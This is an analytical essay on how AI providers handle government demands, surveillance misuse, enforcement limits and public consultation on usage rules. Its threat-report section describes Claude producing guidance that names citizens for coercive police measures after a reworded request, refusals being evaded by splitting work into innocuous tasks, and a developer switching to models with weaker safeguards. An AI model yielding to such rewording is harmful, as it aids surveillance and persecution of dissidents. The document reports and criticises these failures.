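Suppose the provider has an office in the country, and the government orders it to hand over the name and chat history of everyone who asked its model about a banned march. Refusing is a crime, but the provider can't both obey the order and respect its users' rights, since most of them only asked a question.

The same statute might also produce an order for one account belonging to a suspected kidnapper, which the provider should obey. These two orders are easy to tell apart because the first covers so many people and names the march, but real orders often give only an account name and the title of an offence. Smit and colleagues cite the legal scholar Yael Ronen's argument that a company is badly placed to judge whether a demand for data is proportionate, because it doesn't know what the state knows. Ronen thinks officials should make that judgment and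 courts should review it. This works well in a country with independent courts, but elsewhere a company that leaves the question to the state has in effect decided to obey.

Companies sometimes have very little choice about complying. During Egypt's 2011 revolution, the government ordered Vodafone to shut down its mobile network. The head of Vodafone's Egyptian business later said its staff would have been in grave danger if the company had refused. A provider with no employees or servers in a country is much harder to coerce, though the government can still block its service. Where a provider chooses to open offices may therefore protect more people than anything it does after receiving an order.

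Two clauses in Anthropic's policy treat such laws differently. One forbids customers to identify content to censor on behalf of a government organisation. The other covers advice and decisions in high-risk areas such as credit and medicine, and tells customers to "default to following local laws" that conflict with Anthropic's own requirements. One of those requirements is to tell people that AI helped decide their case. If a government made it illegal to tell loan applicants this, a bank could keep quiet and still comply with the policy. Anthropic says it set these requirements to protect individuals, so it is odd that a law harmful to those individuals can override the requirements.

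### When the law forbids what rights protect

Uganda's Anti-Homosexuality Act of 2023 punishes gay sex with life imprisonment and promoting homosexuality with up to 20 years in prison. If a clinic worker in Kampala asked a model to write a leaflet telling gay men where to get an HIV test, a prosecutor could call the leaflet promotion. Under the UN Human Rights Committee's reasoning in *Toonen v. Australia*, the law violates the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which Uganda has joined.

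Anthropic's rule against breaking local law makes no exception for unjust laws. Read literally, it makes both the leaflet and the banned opposition movement's call for free elections misuse. The policy also bans discrimination based on sexual orientation, but that rule covers what users do to other people and doesn't exempt the clinic worker from the criminal law.

OpenAI bans "illicit activities, goods, or services" without specifying whose law makes them illicit. It also forbids customers from interfering with people's "exercise of human rights", so the clinic worker could argue that an HIV leaflet can't sensibly count as illicit under the same policy. The worker would have a weaker argument under Anthropic's text. But OpenAI also tells users that its rules are "no substitute for legal requirements", and it alone decides which reading of its policy applies.

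China's 2023 rules for generative AI show how much damage a usage policy that bans breaking local law could do. A company that offers a public AI service in China must act against users it finds engaging in illegal activity, which can mean suspending their accounts, and must keep records and report the matter to the authorities. Chinese prosecutors have used the offence of "picking quarrels and provoking trouble" against peaceful activists. If someone asked a model to help organise a petition, the provider might have to report them, and the ban would let it claim that it was only enforcing its own terms. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers its services in mainland China, but any government where they do operate could impose a similar duty.

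Providers understandably use these catch-all clauses because nobody can list every crime, and they don't want to appear to invite customers to commit the ones they left out. But the clauses add little protection, because the policies already name fraud, trafficking, weapons and dozens of other harms. A provider could limit the catch-all to conduct that harms others, or state that it doesn't treat the peaceful exercise of internationally recognised rights as misuse. The first option is probably safer for local staff, since a prosecutor could present the second as an invitation to break the law. Neither option would exempt the provider from laws that apply to it directly.

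### Yahoo and Shi Tao

In April 2004, Chinese officials told newspaper editors how to handle the coming 15th anniversary of the Tiananmen Square killings. Shi Tao, a journalist in Hunan province, used a Yahoo email account to send his notes on the instructions to a website in New York. Two days later, the state security bureau in Beijing asked Yahoo's office there for information about the account, and Yahoo supplied it. In 2005 a court cited that information as evidence when it sentenced Shi to ten years in prison for illegally providing state secrets to foreigners.

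Yahoo told the US Congress in 2006 that it had not known what the investigation was about. The following year a human rights group published the order, which listed the suspected offence as providing state secrets abroad. That charge can describe espionage, but Chinese authorities had also used it against journalists. Someone at Yahoo who knew Chinese politics might have recognised the danger and asked what the secret was. Yahoo settled a lawsuit with the families of Shi and another prisoner in November 2007. Shi left prison in 2013.

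Once the order arrived, Yahoo's staff in Beijing could have gone to prison for refusing it. The company's more avoidable mistake was running an email service whose records those staff could be forced to hand over. Under the UN principles, which came later, Yahoo contributed to the harm, so some form of compensation was appropriate. The case also led to the Global Network Initiative, which Yahoo, Google and Microsoft helped found in 2008.

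### Google's search service in China

Google opened a censored search site for China in January 2006. It told users when it had removed results, which its Chinese competitors generally did not do. It also kept its email and blogging services off the Chinese site, so that the police could not simply order a local office to identify a writer. Google argued that Chinese users were better off with an incomplete search engine than with no search engine or one that hardly worked.

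In January 2010 Google disclosed a cyberattack from China that targeted the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists, and said it was no longer willing to censor its search results there. That March it began sending Chinese users to its uncensored site in Hong Kong. The Chinese government then filtered the results itself, and in 2014 it blocked most of Google's services. Baidu, the leading Chinese search engine, took over much of Google's market.

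Google's withdrawal ended its own participation in Chinese censorship but didn't reduce that censorship, and users lost a search engine that at least disclosed that it removed results. In 2018, however, The Intercept revealed that Google was developing a censored search app for China, called Dragonfly. Employees and human rights groups protested, and a Google executive told the US Senate in July 2019 that the company had ended the project.

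### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Unit 8200 is the Israeli military's main electronic intelligence unit. On 6 August 2025 The Guardian, reporting with the Israeli magazine +972, revealed that the unit had been storing Palestinians' phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank on Microsoft's Azure cloud since 2022. Berger (2025), in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*, writes that the unit lacked the capacity to store a whole population's calls and designed the system to analyse millions of them a day. By July 2025, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, though The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* reports that it was unclear whether all of it belonged to Unit 8200.

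In May 2025, after an earlier review, Microsoft said it believed it had kept its human rights commitments in Israel and Gaza. After The Guardian's report, Microsoft (2025) hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate and stated that its standard terms prohibited storing calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. The investigators had examined only Microsoft's own business records, not the customer's files, and had found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's report, including records of the ministry's storage use in the Netherlands.

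In this case, the law permitted the abuse, or at least did not stop it. No reported Israeli order required Microsoft to host the recordings, so it could withdraw without breaking the law. Smith presented the decision as an ordinary commercial one, writing that "Microsoft is not a government or a country" and that every company decides what to offer its customers.

The practical effect was smaller than the announcement suggested. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF’s access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* quotes reports that the unit apparently moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the Guardian article and planned to use Amazon's cloud. Amazon did not respond to The Guardian's request for comment. Amazon's published policy bans only unlawful tracking, so it might allow what Microsoft's terms forbid. According to Berger,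 Israeli military officials said that they had backed up the data and that the army had lost no operational capability. They had an interest in saying so, but the reported transfer makes their claim plausible.

Microsoft closed the matter on 4 June 2026. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* left the findings unchanged and noted that the ministry had been able to submit evidence that its use complied with the terms. The company continues to sell the ministry software, cloud services and AI translation. It also announced five changes to its procedures, which Davies and Abraham (2026), in *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures*, describe as tighter controls on work with national security agencies. The changes include more thorough reviews before such contracts and a channel for employees to report concerns anonymously. None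 of them offers anything to the people whose calls the unit recorded. Under the UN principles, Microsoft would be responsible for helping to repair the harm if it contributed to the surveillance, but not if the surveillance was only linked to its products. The summary doesn't address which of these applies.

In one of the changes, Microsoft promises to give clearer guidance to employees who hold security clearances from foreign governments and to keep obeying clearance laws. Those laws can also create a conflict, since an employee who knows how an intelligence agency uses the cloud may commit a crime by telling headquarters. Smit and colleagues heard of a similar problem in other industries, where some local teams could not even share the text of certain regulations with their company's lawyers abroad.

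Some investors want Microsoft to do more. IPJC (2026), a shareholder group, points out that journalists, not Microsoft's own checks, discovered the misuse. In *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), Investor Advocates for Social Justice asks shareholders to support a report on whether those checks work. A similar proposal won just over 26% of the vote in 2025, and the next vote is due on 8 December 2026.

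### Sovereignty and the charge of imperialism

States have a right to govern their own territory, including by making laws that a foreign company dislikes. If every company obeyed only the laws it approved of, a small country could hardly regulate a large provider. This is a serious objection to a provider that operates in a country while secretly ignoring its laws, but a much weaker one to a provider that declines to sell there.

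A state's treaty commitments also matter. As Smit and colleagues note, a state may not use its own law to excuse breaking a treaty. Israel ratified the Covenant in 1991. It disputes that the treaty applies in the West Bank and Gaza, but the International Court of Justice rejected that view in 2004. China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it, so a provider that cites Article 17 in Beijing appeals to a standard China has not fully accepted. Even when a state clearly breaches a treaty, other states and the treaty's committee are supposed to respond. No treaty gives a software company that job, which is a good reason for a provider to limit itself to deciding what it will and won't supply.

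Critics who make the charge of imperialism say "human rights" is a polite name for Western preferences. One company representative told Smit and colleagues that what the company saw as the rule of law, people elsewhere might see as imperialism. The charge is sometimes fair. Smit and colleagues found that companies tended to follow the law of their home country, or of another major market, when they thought its protections were stronger, which is different from following international standards. For example, the Covenant requires states to prohibit incitement to racial hatred, but the United States has a reservation to that article because of its own protections for speech. An American provider that refused on principle to help a German website remove such incitement would be applying American law abroad.

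The charge that these protections are foreign is less convincing when the people asking for them are Ugandan or Chinese. The clinic worker in Kampala did not get the idea that gay men need HIV tests from an American company. When a government calls her request foreign, it is taking a side in a disagreement among its own citizens.

### Rival states and abandoned users

A third objection is that companies invoke human rights mainly in countries their home government already dislikes. OpenAI's national security principles give this some support, since they assign the United States "a distinctive role" and count an alliance with it in a partner's favour. A Chinese official could reasonably ask whether OpenAI would judge a surveillance programme in Beijing the same way as an identical one in an allied capital.

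Treating governments differently isn't always hypocritical. The four tests assess safeguards, so a programme that judges can stop may pass where an otherwise identical one that they can't stop fails, but being an ally doesn't count as a safeguard. A provider could answer the objection by applying the tests to an ally and publishing the result, particularly when the ally fails. Microsoft's action against a unit of the Israeli military is useful evidence because Israel is a close American ally. According to Berger, Israeli reporters called it the first time a major US technology company had openly imposed sanctions on the country.

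Berger also worries that security agencies may stop relying on foreign companies that can cut them off, which would put the agencies beyond those companies' influence. Yet Berger thinks the companies are an important check, because courts in many democracies defer to the executive on national security and an agency under pressure after a failure will want to collect more data. The two points are compatible if the companies publish their limits before an agency stores anything with them.

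The last objection is that a provider's departure can hurt the users it leaves behind. When a foreign AI model becomes unavailable, they may switch to a domestic one that has to report them to the police. Google's departure from China arguably left ordinary users worse off, but Shi Tao would have been safer if Yahoo had never offered him an account that its Beijing office could trace. A service that keeps no records within the police's reach probably does more good by staying, even with some censorship, but one that collects private conversations under police control may harm users more than its absence would.

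A provider can often avoid the choice by cutting off the abuser instead of the country. The Danish drug company Lundbeck learned that American prisons were using its epilepsy drug pentobarbital for executions. As Smit and colleagues describe, it kept selling the drug for patients, but only through a single channel under contracts that prohibited its use in executions. Microsoft disabled specific services for one Israeli unit and continued to serve the rest of the country.

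### Five steps, from a narrow reading to withdrawal

The UN principles, the Global Network Initiative's methods and the three cases suggest a procedure for a provider to follow when a government customer or regulator demands something that fails the four tests. The order to name everyone who asked about a banned march is an example of such a demand.

1. **Read the order narrowly.** The provider asks for it in writing, with the legal basis and the name of the responsible official. If the statute covers only suspects, it hands over nothing about people who merely asked a question.
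2. **Challenge it.** The provider asks the agency to withdraw or reduce the order, and goes to court if it can. Industry groups and other governments may help, especially if competitors have received the same order.
3. **Limit the service.** The provider stops keeping chat histories in that country, or removes the feature that creates the risk. It should do this before an order arrives where possible, because deleting records afterwards may be a crime.
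4. **Disclose.** It tells the affected users, if the law allows, and publishes how many orders it received and how many it obeyed. If it has to censor answers, it tells users that something is missing.
5. **Withdraw.** If the abuse is severe and the earlier steps have failed, it ends the contract or leaves the country, after assessing who would suffer and giving ordinary users time to save their work.

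The provider doesn't have to follow these steps in sequence. If handing over the names would probably lead to torture, the provider should refuse at once. A two-year appeal is no use unless the court suspends the order in the meantime. If the law permits the abuse but doesn't require it, the provider can decline the work without going to court.

The procedure doesn't settle whether a company should ever stay in a country and openly break its law. Some foreign companies did so in apartheid South Africa by adopting the Sullivan Principles, which committed them to desegregated workplaces and equal pay in conflict with the law of the time. One company representative told Smit and colleagues that "sometimes you need to break the law in the most ethical way possible". A company willing to pay a fine still can't reasonably accept a prison sentence on an employee's behalf, and the UN principles don't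 explain how to weigh that employee's liberty against a user's.

Secrecy can also defeat most of the steps. If the order forbids the provider to reveal it, users can't object and outside groups can't help. If a security clearance prevents local staff from telling headquarters about an abuse, nobody with the power to start the procedure will know there is a reason to. Even without secrecy, the provider has no service to limit or withdraw once customers have downloaded the model.

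A company also cannot easily withdraw from its home country. In 2007 the US government ordered Yahoo to help it monitor foreign targets' communications without individual warrants. Yahoo refused and argued before a secret court that the order violated the Constitution. The government asked the court to fine the company $250,000 a day until it obeyed. Yahoo lost, complied, and lost again on appeal in 2008. The public learned about the threatened fine only in 2014, when the court documents were unsealed.

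## Whether providers can enforce the lines they write

A ban on tracking dissidents only protects people if the provider can stop customers who ignore it. Providers can do this in four ways: holding customers to a contract, training the model to refuse, monitoring accounts for misuse, and cutting off access. All four depend on the provider seeing how customers use the model, and it often sees least of the customers who could do the most harm.

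### Four means of enforcement

A contract term deters customers who fear losing the service or being sued. But the provider has to find out about a breach before it can act, and Microsoft learned from journalists what Unit 8200 was storing.

A model can refuse a request without anyone at the company watching, but its decision is based only on what the user shows it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes a user who built spyware aimed at people in Iran. Claude refused nine in ten openly malicious requests, but did worse when the user split the work into small, innocent-looking programming tasks over several sessions.

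Monitoring can catch misuse that isn't apparent from a single request, because software and investigators can compare many requests. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, leads also come from intelligence partners and public sources. Providers need records to make these comparisons. When software connects directly to OpenAI's models, OpenAI by default keeps the logs for up to 30 days.

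To cut someone off, the provider has to know which accounts belong to them. Anthropic closed 16 accounts to remove two linked Iranian surveillance units. Across all its rules, it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Users filed 398,000 appeals and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, a little over one appeal in ten. The company doesn't break these totals down by rule, so they don't show how many bans were related to surveillance.

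### Customers the provider cannot see

Some business customers have zero data retention, which means the provider does not keep their prompts or the model's answers after processing a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says its staff cannot review this content and its existing safety systems check each exchange separately. OpenAI makes these customers responsible for their own users' compliance. It can withdraw zero retention from a customer to investigate a severe risk, but only after telling the customer in writing, which gives a customer that is breaking the rules time to stop or move to another provider.

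In August 2026 the two largest American developers of closed models were taking opposite approaches to retaining customer data to detect misuse. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic required business customers of its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to let it keep their data for 30 days. Anthropic expected customers to dislike this but thought it essential for detecting attacks that span several requests. OpenAI instead announced Private Safety Processing, in which software looks for patterns in content that the customer stores, or that OpenAI stores under the customer's encryption keys. OpenAI receives only the type and severity of any suspected misuse.

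A signal like that may be enough to catch a hacker. It is less useful for surveillance, because the same search of phone records can be permitted or forbidden depending on whether the person consented or the provider approved the use. To find out which, OpenAI would have to ask the customer, who decides what to share.

Keeping more data also endangers the people the rules protect. A provider with logs that could expose a police force's misuse of a model may also have logs of an activist's questions, and a government can order it to hand over either, as China did with Yahoo. It would make sense to keep more data about powerful institutions than about individuals. Current practice is closer to the reverse, since OpenAI, according to Axios, offers zero retention to eligible businesses but not to people with ordinary ChatGPT subscriptions.

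Resellers hide who the user is. Anthropic found that two Chinese developers, Moonshot and DeepSeek, had been secretly passing some of their own customers' requests to Claude. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts. One user, probably linked to the Chinese military, thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model and uploaded footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu to check whether one person was behaving abnormally. Another group was building a tool for a city police force to compare people's movements with police records. Anthropic could read these requests, but the accounts it could close belonged to the network, not the police. Anthropic now asks some suspicious accounts to verify their identity.

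On classified networks, the customer may run the model where the provider has no access. Anthropic could not monitor or shut down the models it had supplied to the Pentagon, so it would have relied on the Pentagon's word and Claude's refusals to uphold its two restrictions.

| How the customer gets the model | Does the provider's refusal training apply? | Can the provider review what the customer does? | Can it cut off access? |
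|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | Yes | Yes, while it keeps logs | Yes |
| Zero data retention | Yes | Only through automated signals | Yes |
| Reseller | Yes | It sees requests but may not know who sent them | Only the reseller's accounts |
| Classified network run by the customer | Yes, as adjusted for that customer | Usually not | Not on Anthropic's account of its Pentagon deployment |
| Downloaded model | Until someone trains it away | No | No |

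### Licences for models anyone can download

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can run the model on their own computer. The developer can then enforce its rules only through the licence and the model's refusals, which a skilled user can remove with further training.

A user who breaks the usage policy in Meta's Llama licence breaches the licence itself, and Meta can then end the user's rights and require them to delete the model. DeepSeek's earlier licences worked in a similar way. The December 2024 licence for the first version of its V3 model prohibited all military use and the unauthorised spreading of personal information. A month later, DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which requires only that anyone who passes the model on include the copyright notice and the licence text. An army that used V3 to compile files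 on civilians would have breached its licence, but using R1 for the same purpose would not breach the MIT licence.

Developers of leading open models, including Alibaba and Meta, have mostly moved towards licences without use restrictions. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under a modified MIT licence whose only added condition was that very large commercial services display the model's name. OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, use the Apache 2.0 licence, with a short policy requiring users to obey the law. OpenAI's ban on mass domestic surveillance therefore does not cover the gpt-oss models.

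A developer that drops use restrictions from its licence loses some control, but only a limited amount. Klyman points out that these licences depend on copyright, and nobody knows whether copyright protects a model's weights. A developer may also be unable to sue someone who got the model from another user. Companies with lawyers will usually comply anyway, because they don't want to be the test case. A ban on military use would probably have kept a publicly traded defence contractor from building a product on V3, but a secret police force would have ignored it.

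### What the threat reports document

OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on misuse they have found. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes several banned accounts whose users were apparently connected to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked ChatGPT to help with promotional material and project plans for a tool that would scan X, Facebook, YouTube and other platforms for political, ethnic and religious content. Another wanted a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by "high-risk" people connected with Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China. Neither asked ChatGPT to do the monitoring. OpenAI could not establish whether any agency used the tools, so the bans may have stopped only the drafting of these documents.

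OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a similar request. A user asked ChatGPT for a concept for a system that would collect posts by "key persons", store them and send alerts to officials. ChatGPT wrote about 500 words on storing and managing data and offered no ideas for collecting it. OpenAI presents this as a limited answer. It was limited, but it still helped with storage, which a surveillance system needs.

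Anthropic's cases are more serious because Claude did much of the work. In one, a user connected with China's police asked for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the official term for suppressing unrest. Claude refused, but after the user reworded the request, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for measures such as intercepting their petitions and summoning them for coercive interviews. In a linked case, Claude complied over many sessions and nothing stopped it. Anthropic banned the accounts and acknowledged that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly".

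In the most worrying case, a single subscriber, probably a consultant in Mali's capital, used Claude to engineer a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The platform covered about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks and could produce a dossier on any phone number. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the subscriber had the warrant check removed from the part that wrote the dossiers. Anthropic banned the account, but the platform kept working because it ran a different model on the intelligence service's own computers.

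Outsiders can check these accounts best where the misuse left public traces. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement whose reports mentioned a hashtag attacking the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, now prime minister. OpenAI found the hashtag on several platforms, where anyone could search for it. The same user described spreading false news of a dissident's death, an incident Voice of America had already reported in 2023. Outsiders can check much less of the Mali case, since the important evidence is in Anthropic's records and on the intelligence service's computers.

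Readers also can't check which cases the companies left out. Anthropic says it chose the most notable cases, and its surveillance cases involve China, Iran, Mali and a commercial vendor, but no American agency. American agencies may have kept to the rules, had exceptions to them, or used Claude where Anthropic could not look, and the report is consistent with all of these explanations.

### If one provider refuses, another will sell

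Some people conclude from cases like Mali that refusing to help a security agency is pointless. They argue that the agency will get the same help from another provider, so the one that refuses loses a customer and protects nobody. This argument assumes that an equally good substitute exists, that switching is easy, and that a refusal matters only if it changes the outcome.

Good evidence supports the first two assumptions for some kinds of work. In October 2025, ChatGPT refused when the user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked it to plan the campaign against Takaichi. Within weeks the user returned with a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. By the user's account, the wider operation had hundreds of staff and ran Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on its own machines. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had already noted that the people the company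 banned increasingly used several models. By late 2026 the best downloadable models were only months behind the best closed ones. That lag hardly matters for translating posts or sorting them by political opinion, because neither task needs the newest model.

It matters more for difficult engineering, where users have behaved as though the substitutes were worse. Chinese and Iranian operators used VPNs and false identities to reach American models that were not offered in their countries, although free Chinese models were available. OpenAI called it ironic that Chinese operators used American AI to campaign against American AI, and said it could not tell why they had. Convenience could explain some of this. DeepSeek and Moonshot forwarded requests to Claude partly to collect its answers and train their own models on them, which makes future substitutes better.

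Another Chinese developer, Zhipu, tried to extract hacking skills from Anthropic's Fable model to train its own, but gave up on Fable after its safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu's employees then switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model because, Anthropic reports, they judged the safeguards there to be weaker. Refusal moved the project to models that seemed less protected but did not end it, which is a reason for providers to coordinate.

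Whether an abusive agency can get help depends largely on the least careful supplier. If five companies sell equivalent models and each independently refuses nine out of ten of the agency's requests, an agency that tries all five will still get help 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41). If a sixth model is free to download and has no restrictions, the figure rises to 100%, and the five companies' refusals matter only to the extent that the sixth model is worse than theirs.

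### Complicity and cost

Even if a perfect substitute existed, the third assumption would be doubtful. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a chemist, George, who needs work and is offered a job developing chemical weapons. If he declines, someone more enthusiastic about the research will take the job. Williams thought it mattered that George would be the one doing it. He thought a theory that considers only the total outcome leaves this out. A company asked to build a list of dissidents is in George's position. If it refuses and another company builds the list, the dissidents are no better off, but they have no complaint against the company that refused.

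Withdrawing can protect a provider's conscience at other people's expense, because a provider that stays might be able to insist on warrants, whereas its replacement would not. That is a fair reason to accept some police work, but it depends on the provider being able to see whether the agency respects the conditions. The provider can't know whether it is restraining the agency on a network it has no access to.

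Refusing also makes abuse more expensive, even when it doesn't prevent it. Before AI, the Malian platform would have required a team of engineers. Anthropic also describes a Chinese unit watching religious leaders that had shrunk from many teams of analysts to one office producing thousands of investigations a month. Engineers and analysts have to be paid, and some quit, object or talk to journalists. A model that does their work removes those obstacles, and refusal restores some of them. This may achieve very little against an agency with hundreds of staff. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a Russian front organisation in Latin America whose published research came mostly from local employees who apparently didn't know whom they worked for. Banning ChatGPT accounts would not have stopped them writing it.

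### Whether an unverifiable line is a commitment

For the people it protects, a red line that no outsider can verify is only a statement of what the company intends. The promise can still bind the provider, which may sincerely keep it on a classified network and whose employees may resign if it doesn't. But a journalist deciding whether it is safe to phone a source needs a reason to rely on the line, and the company's private good faith doesn't provide one.

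Government customers can't be expected to supply the missing evidence. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, found that the US Department of Homeland Security and ICE had not met even the Trump administration's minimal standards for disclosing their use of AI. OpenAI is offering oversight bodies $5 million in training, technical support and credits, and plans to test tools that let them examine what an agency asked a model and how the model answered. The findings will go only to authorised officials, and OpenAI says it has no oversight role over governments. But a company with its own ban on mass domestic surveillance still has to find out whether a customer has broken that ban, even though it should not judge whether an agency acted lawfully.

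Providers could disclose some useful information about enforcement without revealing secrets. For each type of customer, a provider could state what it can see, how long it keeps records and whether it can switch the model off. It could also report its bans by rule and by type of customer, including how many government customers it has warned or cut off. Providers could regularly publish their failures too. Anthropic's admission that Claude helped after first refusing is more informative than its total of 11.4 million bans.

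To show that a provider had enforced its red lines with approved customers, an independent auditor would have to examine a random sample of their use, with a security clearance where necessary, and publish a finding on each line. Investors rely on auditors in much the same way, without seeing a company's ledgers themselves. The provider shouldn't choose the auditor alone, and the contract would have to guarantee the auditor access before the customer starts using the model. If the customer refuses, the provider can decline the contract or say publicly that it can't verify whether that customer follows the red lines. For a model that anyone can download, no audit is possible, and the provider should say that its red lines don't apply.

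## Whether consulting people at risk has changed any policy

An independent auditor could tell the public whether a provider enforces its ban on tracking dissidents, but not whether the ban covers the right things. A dissident may worry less about her phone's location than about a model that matches her writing style to an anonymous blog, and the people drafting the ban may never have thought of that. The obvious way to find out what the ban should cover is to ask dissidents before settling the wording.

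### What counts as consultation

Suppose a provider is rewriting its rule on police use of phone location records. It has consulted people at risk only if, while it could still change the rule, it asked people whom the police are more likely to track, such as migrants or residents of a heavily policed neighbourhood. The provider might also learn from a software company that sells to police and complains that the old rule was too strict, but that is user feedback. A retired intelligence lawyer who reviews the draft gives expert advice. The provider might learn something, too, from a poll asking 2,000 adults whether they worry about surveillance, from engineers who tell management what they would refuse to build, and from protesters outside the office, but none of these is a consultation with people at risk.

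Under Principle 18 of the UN Guiding Principles, a company should assess how it might harm people's rights, and the assessment should involve "meaningful consultation with potentially affected groups". According to the UN commentary, companies should make these assessments before major decisions, including policy changes, and consult people directly, allowing for language and other barriers. Where that isn't possible, they should consider alternatives such as independent experts and human rights defenders. A company that relies on expert advice therefore ought to have a reason for not asking the people themselves. The principle allows for a company's size, so a start-up may do less than OpenAI. In practice many companies do very little. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meaningful rights-holders engagement is key for human rights impact assessments* describes affected communities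 as still excluded from the process.

A tougher standard comes from American urban planning. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), Arnstein ranked eight ways officials deal with the people their programmes affect. The bottom two, manipulation and therapy, only pretend to involve anyone. Arnstein called the next three (informing, consultation and placation) tokenism, because people may speak or advise but officials keep the right to decide. Only the top three (partnership, delegated power and citizen control) give citizens some power to decide.

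A company could fully comply with Principle 18 of the UN principles and still reach only the fourth of Arnstein's eight rungs. The all-affected principle supports Arnstein's higher standard, since it entitles the people affected by a decision to a share in making it. The UN principles require less because they treat consultation mainly as a way for a company to learn what harm it might do. It is fair to judge today's usage policies by the UN standard first, since a policy that fails it would also fail Arnstein's.

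### A test with four parts

It is reasonable to say that consultation changed a policy if all four of these are true:

1. The provider asked identifiable people at risk, or organisations they had chosen to speak for them, before it settled the text.
2. A public record shows what they said, at least in summary.
3. The text changed in the direction they asked for.
4. The provider credits their input, or the timing makes other explanations unlikely.

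"Identifiable" means that outsiders can tell which group the provider asked, for instance Uyghur exiles in Germany. Nobody needs their names.

Without the first condition, any opinion poll would count. The fourth keeps coincidences from being counted. A migrants' group that asked OpenAI in late 2024 to limit biometric sorting might have credited itself with the company's January 2025 revision, although the EU's AI Act was the more likely cause.

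The test misses cases where people at risk persuade a provider to keep a clause that it meant to delete, because the text stays the same and outsiders never hear about it. It also misses any consultation that both sides kept private.

### Asking a cross-section of the public

Anthropic ran an experiment in public input in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers asked 1,002 American adults to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. They turned the most widely supported rules into a constitution, a list of written principles for training a model. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and ones that no constitution could put into effect, which left 275.

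To choose among the 275 statements, they sorted participants into two opinion groups by how they had voted and calculated a score for each statement:

group-aware consensus = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees.

Statements needed a score of about 0.72 to be included. If 95% of one group and 70% of the other agreed with a statement, it scored 0.665 and was excluded, even though at least 70% of all participants supported it.

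*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the two opinion groups' levels of agreement partly answers this, because a large group of dissenters can block a principle, but it doesn't help a small group. A community that makes up 1% of adults would supply about ten of the 1,002 participants. If those ten split evenly between the two opinion groups, a statement that they opposed and everybody else supported would still score 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98. A protection that only those ten people wanted would score almost zero.

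The sample had other gaps. Huang and colleagues screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because their pilot data had been poor without this filter. Their survey company couldn't balance the sample by race. They also removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity", which was reasonable because rewriting a constitution doesn't enable a model to contact the police. But an undocumented migrant would have had strong views about that statement, and a provider could put such a rule in its own policies.

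The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias across nine social dimensions than one trained on Anthropic's, and did equally well on language and maths tests. It was a research model, but in March 2024 Anthropic said it had added a principle on disability rights from this research to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. However, a constitution shapes how Claude answers and doesn't set rules for what a police force may do with Claude. The principle also came from a cross-section of the public, whom the researchers had not recruited for any experience of disability.

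OpenAI also consulted the public on the Model Spec, its document on how its models should behave. It first ran pilot studies with around 1,000 people, according to its *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a larger effort to turn public opinion into changes of wording. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each reviewed five to 20 prompts on subjects where people disagree. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers and explained their ranking. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and its rankings matched theirs about 80% of the time. The rankings differed mostly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

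Researchers and AI models drafted changes to close these gaps, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a secondary account, reports that OpenAI adopted a clarification that the models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience. According to the same account, participants also wanted more freedom to get tailored political content, which OpenAI refused because of the risk of individualised targeting on a large scale, and erotica for consenting adults, which it postponed.

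If that account is right, following the public's input would have weakened a protection against political targeting, and OpenAI kept the protection. This counts in favour of OpenAI's judgement, but it also shows why a sample of the public can't stand in for people at risk. Participants ranked answers to one prompt at a time, as users of the tool would, and OpenAI acknowledged that this left out wider effects such as mass political persuasion. A voter on a campaign's list sees the matter differently from a person who wants help writing to voters. OpenAI also didn't check with the participants that its proposed wording was what they had meant.

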